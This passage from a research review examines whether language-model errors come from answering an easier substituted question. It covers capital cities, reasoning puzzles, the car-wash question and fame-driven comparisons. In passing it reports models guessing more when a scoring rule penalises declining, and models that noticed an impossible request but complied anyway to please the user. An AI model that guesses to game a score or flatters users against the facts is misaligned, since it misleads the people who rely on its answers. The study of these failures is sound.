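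The strong reading also needs evidence from inside the model, and the method in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) might help provide it. The paper isolated a list of numbers that represents the step from a country to its capital, and added it to the internal activity of GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Without the list, GPT-J continued a sentence about travelling to Italy by recommending Florence. With the list added, it continued the same sentence about Saint Lucia with the capital, Castries. If researchers could isolate a similar list for "famous city", they could check whether it is active when a model answers "Sydney", and whether removing it changes the answer to "Canberra".

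### Asking for capitals and for famous cities

In Kahneman and Frederick's design, one group judges the target attribute and a separate group judges the heuristic attribute. This is easy to apply to a language model, because separate conversations can serve as separate groups. Researchers would choose only countries whose capital is not the largest city. They would ask for each country's capital in one set of conversations and for a famous large city in that country in the other.

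The hypothesis then makes a numerical prediction. Let $F(c)$ be the share of famous-city replies that name city $c$, and let $k$ be the capital. The capital cannot be a wrong answer, so the wrong answers to the capital question should be distributed as

$$W(c)=\frac{F(c)}{1-F(k)}\qquad (c\neq k)$$

Suppose 100 requests for a famous Australian city produced Sydney 70 times, Melbourne 20, Brisbane 6 and Canberra 4. Then Sydney should account for 70/96, or 73%, of the wrong capitals, Melbourne for 21% and Brisbane for 6%. A third set of prompts, asking for "a city in Australia", would be a useful control. If those answers predicted the wrong capitals just as well, fame would have no special role, and any strong association between city and country would be enough to produce the errors.

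Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Hu, Lepori and Franke came closest in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025). They collected 42 countries and American states in which the most populous city is not the capital, such as Illinois (Springfield, not Chicago), and 20 in which the wrong option is a weak rival, such as Marseille in France. They tracked, layer by layer, whether each of 18 open models gave a higher probability to the capital or the other city.

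On the 42 difficult items, GPT-2 preferred the populous city in every layer. OLMo-2 13B, a medium-sized model, preferred it in the middle layers and the capital in later ones. The very large Llama 3.1 405B preferred the capital throughout. On the easy items, all three preferred the capital in every layer. Hu and colleagues also computed a "change of mind" score, which measures how far a model leaned towards the wrong city before reaching its final preference. Scores were higher on the difficult items and tended to be highest in medium-sized models.

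We would expect this if a model initially favored the famous city and had to override that preference to choose the capital. But Hu and colleagues didn't ask the models for famous cities, so their experiment has no independent measure of the heuristic attribute. The easy items are ambiguous too, because a model could prefer Paris to Marseille on fame alone. A model that merely started out favoring common city names would also show the same pattern.

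A leading model would make almost no mistakes on the capitals of countries, so a full two-group experiment would need small models or more obscure questions, such as ones about provincial capitals. Alternatively, researchers could look at the second most probable answer. If Canberra ranks first but Sydney always ranks second, the famous city is at least a competing answer.

### Ignorance and a reason to guess

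Kalai and colleagues argue that a model errs because it lacks some facts and its training and testing encourage it to guess. This would explain the errors without the model substituting one question for another. Kalai and colleagues begin with *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, and show that a model will write falsehoods if it cannot tell them from truths.

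Imagine a pool of statements. Half of it consists of true statements drawn from the training text, and the other half of plausible falsehoods picked at random from a set $E$. We can use a language model to sort the pool by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of falsehoods. Suppose it wrongly accepts one. That falsehood makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the pool, because falsehoods fill only half of it. But the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, so it writes that falsehood more than twice as often as the falsehood turns up in the pool. A related argument covers truths that the model wrongly rejects, and the two together give

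$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the rate at which the model writes falsehoods, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate at sorting ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and is usually small after pretraining. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is small too, since each person has 364 wrong dates.

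A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, so it can only learn the date from its training text. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about as high as the share of facts that occur exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays occur exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and *Innovation* (2026) added further lower bounds.

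Later training could teach the model to decline, but most tests give no credit for that. In May 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which included an experiment on the effect of scoring. On the SimpleQA questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini normally declined 63.2% of the time, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. When told that declining would earn nothing, it declined 1.5% of the time, answered 21.8% correctly and got 76.7% wrong. Refusals fell by about 62 percentage points, but correct answers rose by only about 6. The extra errors are guesses, and the change in instructions explains them without a theory of substitution.

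The account has more trouble explaining which wrong answer appears. The theorem about one-off facts assumes that every possible answer was equally likely to be right, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for capitals. A defender can reply that a good guesser uses whatever clues there are. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) describes an example from image recognition, in which researchers showed models equal numbers of pictures from each of the ten most populous cities in several countries. For Brazil, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "São Paulo" 60.3% of the time, although only 10% of the pictures came from there. Outside that experiment, a street scene from Brazil is more likely to come from São Paulo than from any other city, so this may be a sensible guess in an unusual test. Someone who doesn't know a country's capital has a similar reason to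 name its best-known city. If the model guesses this way, ignorance predicts "Sydney" as well as substitution does, and the two explanations differ only on whether the model had "Canberra" available.

Capitals of countries are a poor case for this account. The *Nature* version notes that models rarely get them wrong, because the training text repeats all of them many times. The share of facts that appear only once is then zero, so the bound is uninformative. The researchers point to another cause for errors on well-documented facts, which is that the model represents the facts badly. Their example is the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model can use only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it will be wrong at least half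 the time.

A trigram model uses only the last two words of a prompt, so it responds to a different, shorter prompt. A modern model that did not distinguish "capital" from "main city" would have a subtler version of the same defect. On this view, substitution is one way a model can represent facts badly, so an error can be due to both substitution and poor representation.

### Copied misconceptions

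A model learns from what people write, including their false statements. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tried was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The effect of size is the best evidence for copying, because larger models should be less ignorant but better at reproducing what people usually write. The scores are now out of date, and Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that later stages of training make models repeat common misconceptions less.

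Copying from training text could easily explain some of a model's wrong answers about capitals. Most of the MIT and Princeton students in the Philadelphia study made the mistake, and people like them write a lot of text. The writers would then have made the substitution, and the model would have learned only the result. Even corrections might contribute, since "many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia" puts "Sydney" close to "capital of Australia".

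Outdated text can have the same effect. Rio de Janeiro was the capital of Brazil until 1960 and Lagos was the capital of Nigeria until 1991, so a model that names either may be repeating an answer that used to be correct. Australia is a better test because a model that picks the most famous city would be more likely to answer Sydney, while one that repeats old documents would be more likely to answer Melbourne, where parliament sat until 1927.

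Copying is a less convincing explanation for errors that few people make. In an example from *Truth Forest* (2023), Llama 2-Chat answers "Moscow" when asked for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. It gives the same answer after an adjustment meant to make it more truthful. Presumably few people think that Russia's government is somewhere else, but Moscow is a good answer to the question without its final condition, "What is the biggest city in Europe?" To count this as substitution, one would also have to check that the model could name the capital of Russia.

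### What each account predicts

Several obvious experiments cannot distinguish the three accounts because the accounts overlap. In the table, ignorance is assumed to come with informed guessing, since that is its most plausible form. The last column marks the rows that don't distinguish the accounts.

| Observation | Substitution | Ignorance and guessing | Copied misconceptions | Tells them apart? |
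|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer is a real city in the right country | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| The wrong answer is usually the most famous city | Yes | Yes | Yes, where people make the same mistake | **No** |
| Errors are more common on facts that the training text seldom states | Yes, if such facts are harder to retrieve | Yes | Yes, if few texts contradict the false belief | **No** |
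| The model can state the right answer in another setting | Yes | No | Possible | Counts against ignorance only |
| Making the model use the right fact removes the error | Yes | No, as it has no such fact | Possible | Counts against ignorance only |
| The error occurs where hardly anyone holds the false belief | Yes | Yes | No | Counts against copying only |
| A more prominent rival city causes more errors on capitals that the model can state elsewhere | Yes | No | No | Yes |
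| Errors follow how often texts state the falsehood, whatever the city's fame | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Credit for declining removes most of the errors | Only if the model's confidence is low | Yes | Only if the model's confidence is low | Only if confidence is also measured |
| The computation behind "famous city" answers also produces the wrong capital | Yes, on the strong reading | Possible, if the model uses fame to guess | No | Counts against copying only |

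## Do models answer a familiar question in place of an altered one?

The Codex experiment by Jones and Steinhardt was the first explicit test of attribute substitution in a language model. Misleading function names made nearly every program wrong, but when the name came before the description, 44% of the programs were wrong in a way the name did not suggest. So a conflicting name could make Codex fail without making it answer the question the name suggested.

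Codex may also have been copying whatever stood out in the prompt. When Jones and Steinhardt put an unrelated function containing a useless line before a programming problem, Codex reproduced that line 81% of the time. Attribute substitution does not easily explain this result, because a line such as "return False" does not answer an easier question.

In another of their experiments, Codex more clearly replaced an altered task with a familiar one. Asked to square the sum of its inputs, it correctly named its function "square_sum" but then added up the squares, which programmers often need to do, for example to calculate distances. Across twelve combinations of operations, accuracy was 50% for requests in the usual order and 17% for requests in the reverse order. Where the reversal caused an error, 75% of the programs solved the usual problem instead. The evidence is weak because Codex also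 failed half of the usual requests, and Jones and Steinhardt only conjectured that one order is more common in its training data.

A model can get an altered question wrong in two ways. It may replace the property asked about with another, as attribute substitution requires, or it may ignore one of the question's conditions, as people seem to do when they answer the bat-and-ball problem by saying that the ball costs ten cents.

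### Puzzles and trick questions

The bat-and-ball problem belongs to the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to measure whether people check an answer that comes easily. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) reports how models answered 150 new puzzles based on the test's three questions. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the processor costs $40 more than the cooker. The cooker costs $80, but a late version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered $160. In another, a patch of moss doubles in size every day and covers a rock in 264 days. It covers half the rock on day 263, but GPT-3 answered 132 days. Overall, GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 86.7% of the puzzles and the right answer to 5.3%.

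Hagendorff and Fabi also used 50 trick questions that psychologists call semantic illusions. The classic example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. GPT-3 missed the mistake in 72% of these questions. When asked separately for the facts needed to spot the mistakes, it got all of them right, so a lack of knowledge does not explain its errors.

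It is less clear that GPT-3 was answering a different question. "Two" is the right answer about Noah, but when asked where whales have their gills, GPT-3 answered that they are on the sides of the head, just behind the blowholes. Fish have no blowholes, so this is not the answer to an easier question about fish. The reply keeps the false premise that whales have gills and adds a made-up location. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that people seldom reply to a question by disputing it, so training data contains few examples of such replies.

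At first, the tempting errors became more common as models grew. Small early models such as GPT-1 and GPT-2 mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting. The share of tempting answers was 56% in BLOOM and 63% in LLaMA, two larger open models, and averaged 84.5% in the strongest GPT-3 models. A model can only make the mistake of subtracting 40 from 200 if it is able to do the subtraction. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* describes the same progression from nonsense to humanlike errors, using its own new versions of these puzzles and the Linda problem.

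The errors almost disappeared in later models. GPT-3 answered 10.5% of the 200 questions correctly, ChatGPT 79.5%, and GPT-4 97%. GPT-4 still gave the tempting answer to 8% of the trick questions but to none of the puzzles. The later published study, which added Michal Kosinski as an author, covered ten generations of OpenAI models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote the new versions of the puzzles, so GPT-3 could not have been repeating stored answers to them. Training on the originals should have helped it, if anything, because people who write about the bat-and-ball puzzle usually explain why ten cents is wrong. Prior exposure is a more plausible explanation for the successes of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which may have learned how to solve such puzzles from many worked examples. Hagendorff and Fabi think it unlikely that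 OpenAI trained them specifically on these tests. But when they put 45 solved examples before each question, GPT-3's score rose to 77.5%, nearly matching ChatGPT's, so practice on similar puzzles can produce that kind of improvement.

One test is to remove the "more than" phrase from a puzzle so that the tempting answer becomes correct. If the food processor simply costs $40, the rice cooker does cost $160. GPT-3 solved every puzzle of this type after the change, as we would expect if the phrase had little effect on its answers to the original puzzles. A newer model that had only learned to avoid the obvious answer would fail this version.

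### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026, a new question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that all four chatbots in the original post advised walking. When the company Opper AI tried the question on 53 models, only five got it right across repeated trials.

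The easier question is simple to name here: would you walk or drive that far? Li and colleagues effectively asked it as well. They gave seven open models prompts about a car wash and prompts about a coffee shop, and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For each distance $d$ they measured how strongly the model preferred walking:

$$s(d)=\log P(\text{walk})-\log P(\text{drive})$$

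This is the gap between two logits, as with Canberra and Sydney, and a positive value favours walking. For the coffee shop, $s$ should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be negative everywhere, since no distance makes it sensible to leave the car behind. What Li and colleagues found was closer to

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a roughly constant shift. Six of the seven models advised walking to a car wash 100 metres away, and changed to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their advice depended on a property that has nothing to do with whether the car gets washed.

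The two curves correlated at between 0.80 and 0.97 in every model. The Tom W. study also found a correlation of 0.97, but the correlations here are weaker evidence because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate highly. The shift $\delta$ is more informative, because it would be zero if a model had completely replaced one question with the other. It ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, so the car wash pushed every model towards driving, though usually not far enough.

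The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, which answered the car wash question correctly with a shift of only −2.5. That was enough because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, the preference was 0.9, or a probability of 71%. Subtracting 2.5 gives −1.6, or 17%.

Models sometimes notice the car and still answer wrongly. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) sorted wrong answers to a 100-metre version of the question. In about 70% of them, the model treated the question purely as a matter of distance, and in about 20% it added justifications such as saving fuel. In the remaining 10%, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash and still recommended walking. One of these answers read, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive". On Kahneman's account, noticing the car should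 have corrected the mistake.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 certainly had the relevant knowledge. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), it answered correctly in all 100 trials when the prompt contained only an instruction to reason in a structured way. When the same instruction was part of a longer prompt, it answered correctly in 6 of 20 trials with one prompt and in none of 20 with another. Four of those six correct answers didn't mention that the car had to be there.

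Right answers can therefore mislead too, since a model might say "drive" because it understands the task or because driving is usually the cautious choice. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden condition. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, and only the couch is too heavy to carry. When the condition was absent, the ten models they tested still acted as if it applied in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 was right almost every time when the condition applied, but wrong 18% of the time when it did not.

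A tempting cue cannot explain those unnecessary precautions, since the cue favors the opposite choice. It remains a good explanation for errors on questions that, like the car wash, require something to be present at the destination. The models chose correctly on these questions 73% of the time when the condition applied, compared with 92% to 100% on other kinds of question. Li and colleagues also found that stating the condition outright raised accuracy more than adding an irrelevant clause of the same length, by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, one of Meta's models, and by 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B. Models that rarely missed the condition had little room to improve.

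### Everyday tasks with a catch

The car wash problem is a single question, and it is now famous. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 other two-option questions, called Real-Life Constrained QA. They started from common human word associations and built situations in which the associated action would not work. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 3.6% of the questions incorrectly, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 36.4%.

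Hu and colleagues explain such errors by how often the training text links one thing with another. If the rest of the prompt does not affect which link a model follows, their argument implies that

$$\frac{P(\text{walk})}{P(\text{drive})}\gtrsim\frac{\pi(\text{short distance, walk})}{\pi(\text{car wash, bring the car})}$$

where $\pi$ is the frequency of each link in the training text. If texts linked short distances with walking nine times as often as they linked car washes with bringing a car, the model would give "walk" a probability of at least about 90%. The assumption is a strong one. The shift $\delta$ in the car-wash experiment indicates that the rest of the prompt does count for something. Hu and colleagues treat the assumption as a simplification, and they had no way of measuring the frequencies in the training text of commercial models.

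The answers to their 500 questions are also weak evidence that the models followed a shortcut. With only two options, every wrong answer is the tempting one, so a merely confused model would make the same errors. The researchers did not ask the models the easier questions separately or write versions without the catch. They did test what the models knew in a companion set of questions about scientists.

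In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes figures that invite a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and does not go along with the request. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, did this for 54.8% of the requests, and the worst, MiniMax-M2.7, for 8.8%. Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had already failed, so these results don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

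In many of the failures, the model recognised the trap but complied anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, avoided the trap in 27.1% of its replies, missed it in 28.6%, and mentioned the problem but complied in 44.0%. When it recognised a trap, it still complied about 62% of the time. An unnoticed swap cannot explain this compliance, and eagerness to please the user is a likelier cause.

Failures became more common as the number of figures in a request rose. That fits the idea of a distracting cue, but the requests with more figures may also have been harder in other ways. Wu and colleagues also argue that models have the necessary common sense and fail to use it. They took cases in which four models had noticed the trap but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact on its own. The models answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. But they had already shown some awareness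 of the problem in those cases, so the replies that missed the trap altogether would have been a better test of whether the models had the knowledge.

Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction to check whether a task is feasible helped considerably. But every SaliTrap request contains a trap, so an instruction that made a model more likely to flag any request as infeasible would also raise its score. Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models, using their paired questions. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell when the condition applied, and the gain was about 4 percentage points.

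### Sentence patterns and famous names

A question's grammar can also be a cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The question is meaningless, but its sequence of parts of speech is similar to that of "Where is Paris located?", for which "France" is the right answer. The model apparently named a country because that pattern usually goes with questions about countries.

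Shaib and colleagues then trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on about 21,600 facts, giving each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly in the pattern they had learned, and 90% to 93% when a key word was replaced by its opposite. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 51% when the pattern came from a different subject area. It fell to between 13% and 24% with random words in the right grammatical order, so the success of the nonsense question about Paris is unusual.

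These results show that a model can learn to use grammar as a cue. They are weaker evidence that the model is making a mistake when it does so, because the researchers deliberately kept the training sentences vague. A sentence might say only that one thing has "a fundamental association" with another, which leaves open whether the answer should be a country, an occupation or a genre. The grammatical pattern was the best clue to the kind of answer needed, so using it was reasonable, just as it can be reasonable to judge a city's size by whether you recognize its name. Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in GPT-4o, but they call that result speculative because they do not know what OpenAI trained it on.

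The clearest example of a swapped question comes from a study of models that label texts for researchers. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short descriptions of ordinary people and named those people after 995 public figures. They asked three models to label each person's occupation, age group and country, using only what the text stated or clearly implied. If the text did neither, the correct label was "cannot determine".

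When a text contradicted what the models knew about the celebrity, none of them chose the remembered label. When the text omitted this information, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation 17.0% of the time, age group 14.9% and country 6.8%. For example, it gave Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment when told that "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". It never gave such answers when the same texts had invented names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered "cannot determine" to these three questions.

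Luna was asked what the text said about a person's job, but it answered with the famous person's actual job. Of the 359 labels it supplied in this way, 354 were true of the celebrity. In the Sheryl Crow case, its reasoning stated that she "is identified as an entertainer", although the text did not identify her as one. This looks like an unnoticed swap of one question for the other. The swap is the reverse of the Sydney error, because here factual recall is the easier task and replaces reading.

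A more charitable interpretation is that Luna processed the instruction correctly but gave more weight to being right about the world. A person who read that Sheryl Crow keeps a vegetable garden might also label her a musician, assuming that whoever wanted the labels wanted true ones. This would explain why the gap for occupation rose from 17.0 to 25.7 percentage points when Wang and Song warned Luna that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place. A bonus for giving a definite answer raised it to 29.3. Yet a one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a celebrity's name eliminated the unsupported labels.

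### Swapped questions and ignored conditions

The table applies the four tests from the definition to each case. Several cells have no evidence because most of these researchers set out to show that models fail, and only some tried to find out why.

| Case | Did researchers predict the wrong answer? | Does it move with the cue? | Was the right answer available? | Does prompting the model to use it help? | Kind of error |
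|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex and misleading names | Yes | Yes | Yes, on all 90 prompts | Not tested | Swapped question, or copying |
| Reasoning puzzles (GPT-3) | Yes | Partly | Probably, as the arithmetic is simple | Slightly: 18% right when told to think step by step | Ignored condition |
| Trick questions (GPT-3) | Yes | Not tested | Yes, on all 50 | Partly: 58% right when told to look for false assumptions | Ignored condition |
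| Car wash | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes, with some prompts | **Swapped question**, but only in part |
| Real-Life Constrained QA | Yes, but there was only one wrong option | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Unclear |
| SaliTrap | Partly | Partly | Yes, where the model had noticed the trap | Yes, but without trap-free controls | Ignored condition, or compliance |
| Sentence patterns (OLMo-2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Use of a learned cue |
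| Famous names (GPT-5.6 Luna) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with invented names | Yes | **Swapped question** |

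## Do wrong answers follow fame and association?

When GPT-5.6 Luna labelled Sheryl Crow an entertainer, her fame was competing with an instruction to use only the text. An ordinary factual question comes with no text, so a famous answer competes with what the model has learned about the right one. The hypothesis predicts that wrong answers will tend to be names that are famous or closely associated with the subject, but a good guesser's wrong answers would too. The most useful studies therefore also measure what the model has learned, or change the fame of the wrong answers while keeping the question the same.

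### Which city is larger?

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, come closest to Kahneman and Frederick's design. They asked ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which of two cities has more inhabitants and, in separate prompts, what each city's population is. They measured fame with a ranking based on page views. This let them compare every choice with the truth, the model's own figures and the cities' fame. They did the same for rivers, mountains, stadiums, chili peppers and five other categories.

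Hardly any text compares two cities picked at random, so the models are unlikely to have copied their answers. Ignorance does not fully explain the wrong answers either, because on average every model would have done better by ranking the two items according to its own figures than by answering directly. The smallest models compared items barely better than chance, although their figures contained useful information. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B had more accurate figures than some much larger models but made worse comparisons.

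This result is weaker for cities because the comparison was about population, while the separate prompts were about population including the metropolitan area. One city can be larger than another on one measure and smaller on the other, so some of the apparent contradictions may not be contradictions. This problem doesn't affect rivers or mountains.

It is harder to separate fame from knowledge, because famous things are often bigger. The more famous city was also the larger one in 63% of the pairs, so someone using the recognition heuristic on such pairs would be right roughly that often. The figure was 68% for countries but only 24% for chemical elements, which the models compared by atomic number, because light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are the best known.

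Lehmann and colleagues dealt with this by building a balanced subset of the answers. They recorded four yes-or-no features of each pair:

- whether the larger item is also the more famous one
- whether the prompt mentions the larger item first
- whether the larger item's name is more closely associated with words such as "largest"
- whether the model's own figures put the two items in the right order

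Four such features can combine in 16 ways. The researchers kept the same number of answers for each combination. For Qwen3-32B, this left 4,800 of 22,872 answers about cities. In this balanced subset, the more famous item is the wrong answer exactly half the time, whether or not the model's figures are correct.

They then calculated a *risk ratio* for each feature:

$$RR=\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{the feature is present})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{the feature is absent})}$$

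A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. For fame, the ratio was between about 1.1 and 1.25, and the effect appeared in models of every size. For association with words like "largest", it was about 1.05 to 1.15. Lehmann and colleagues call this association co-occurrence, but it links a name to a description rather than to another name. For example, Palermo is more strongly associated with such words than Islamabad, which has nearly three times as many inhabitants. For the model's own figures, the ratio rose with model size, to around 1.5 in the largest models.

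An example shows how small the effect of fame is. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when the smaller city is more famous. With a ratio of 1.25, it is right 62.5% of the time when the larger city is more famous. It therefore picks the more famous city in 50% of the first group of pairs and 62.5% of the second, or about 56% overall. A model that followed fame in one comparison out of eight and ignored it in the rest would pick the more famous city equally often. With a ratio of 1.1, it would need to follow fame in only one comparison out of twenty.

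The effect probably reflects more than a habit of naming famous places. Half of the prompts asked for the smaller item, so such a habit would help on one half and hurt on the other, and its effects should roughly cancel out. The remaining effect suggests that the models treat fame as a sign of size, as the hypothesis requires. However, because nobody can change a city's fame to see what happens, Lehmann and colleagues could only select suitable pairs. They acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could more easily explain the effects of fame and association than the stronger effects.

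### The strongest bias is not substitution

The order in which the prompt mentioned the two items had more influence than any other feature. Some models tend to choose the first item and others the second. Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tends to choose. At that ratio, a model that is right half the time overall is right about 67% of the time with the favourable order and 33% with the other.

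In the closest test of the hypothesis, the strongest bias depends on the order in which the prompt names the two cities. That order is a property of the prompt, not of either city, so this bias, like anchoring, is not a case of attribute substitution.

Lehmann and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor to forecast each model's choices. The only facts it received about each pair were whether the first item was more famous and whether its name was more strongly associated with words like "largest". It could also learn which position the model preferred. Its forecasts were right 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. For the smallest models, they were better than forecasts based on the model's own figures.

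The comparison favours the predictor, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that small models don't use the knowledge they have. The predictor was trained on the model's earlier choices on the same kind of prompt, whereas the forecasts from the figures involved no training. The predictor could also use the model's preference for a position, so its success doesn't measure how much fame matters.

The larger models' own figures predicted their answers better than the surface cues did, and these models appeared to rely on their figures selectively. The researchers compared answers that followed a model's figures but not the cues with answers that followed the cues but not the figures. The gap between the two stated values was larger in the first group by about 0.79 standard deviations in 32-billion-parameter models, but by only about 0.04 in the smallest models. The large models also tended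 to fall back on the cues when their figures were inaccurate or varied with the wording of the prompt.

A sensible guesser would do the same. If a model estimates the lengths of two rivers at 250 and 260 kilometres and neither estimate is reliable, the rivers' fame may be better evidence. Lehmann and colleagues say that using other cues in such cases may be rational. The large models fit Gigerenzer's account, while the small ones look more like the participants in the Tom W. study. But some of the small models' answers followed neither their estimates nor the cues, and may have been noise.

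Three Qwen3 models used their figures more with thinking than without it, and their accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. In the two larger models, thinking made the effects of fame, association and order negligible. In the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, fame and association mattered about as much as without thinking, and order mattered less but was still decisive.

This is what the hypothesis predicts if thinking leads a model to retrieve the two numbers and compare them. But the text the models generated was often less orderly. In many cases a model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers that supported it. Sometimes the numbers also differed from those the model gave when asked directly. Qwen3-32B's direct answers put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686. While thinking about which was lower, it put them at about 1,482 and 1,547 metres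 and correctly chose Mount Davis, which is 979 metres high. Its direct answers would have led it to choose Grand Colombier, so thinking had not simply made it use a fact it had already stated.

This study comes closer than the others to meeting all four conditions in the definition. The easier question was clear in advance, the answers shifted with fame, the models had relevant figures, and thinking reduced the bias. But fame accounted for only a small part of the models' choices, and all ten models are much less capable than today's best.

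### Are wrong answers more famous than right ones?

A comparison question has only two possible answers. When a model has to come up with a name itself, thousands of wrong answers are possible, so the one it gives reveals more.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They estimated each answer's popularity from the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and its co-occurrence with the subject of the question from the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. For ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version), roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, depending on the kind of question. Between 20% and 40% co-occurred more often with the subject than the right ones did. Ni and colleagues conclude that models which fail to recall a fact tend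 to give popular or closely associated names instead.

Their own more detailed figures give less support to that conclusion:

| Questions that the model got wrong | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median popularity of the right answer (ChatGPT) | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median popularity of the wrong answer (ChatGPT) | **5** | 39 | **186** |
| Median co-occurrence of the right answer (ChatGPT) | 5 | 7 | 1 |
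| Median co-occurrence of the wrong answer (ChatGPT) | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Wrong answer more popular than the right one (other five models) | 48–64% | 44–60% | 69–79% |
| Wrong answer co-occurred more (other five models) | 5–10% | 9–16% | 33–47% |

For films, ChatGPT's wrong names were typically much less popular than the right ones. This may be partly because the researchers set popularity to zero for names they could not find, which would include names the model had made up. For songs, the wrong names were slightly more popular. The difference was large and in the predicted direction only for birthplaces.

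The percentages also need a comparison with chance. Let $G$ be the popularity of the name a model gives and $T$ that of the right answer. If the model picked its wrong answers at random from the same pool that the right answers come from, then

$$P(G>T)=\frac{1-P(G=T)}{2}\le\frac{1}{2}$$

So a model with no preference for popular names would still give a more popular one almost half the time. The rates for films and songs, 44% to 64%, are close to that.

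Even 50% is too low an estimate of how often a random guess would be more popular than the right answer, because models tend to miss questions whose answers are obscure. The median popularity of the right birthplace was 132 when ChatGPT answered correctly and 75 when it didn't. If the right answers to the missed questions typically rank at the 30th percentile for popularity, a random guess will be more popular than the right answer 70% of the time.

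A good guesser would score higher still. Suppose 30% of players come from one big city and 1% from each of seventy small towns. The best guess about an unknown player is always the big city. That guess is right 30% of the time, and whenever it is wrong, the city is more popular than the right answer. Every error would then lean towards fame, even though the guesser had not confused fame with birthplace.

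ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces look rather like this. Its 8,667 wrong answers named only about 1,150 different places, whereas most of its wrong directors and performers appeared just once. So informed guessing would also produce the birthplace result, which is the study's strongest evidence that wrong answers follow fame.

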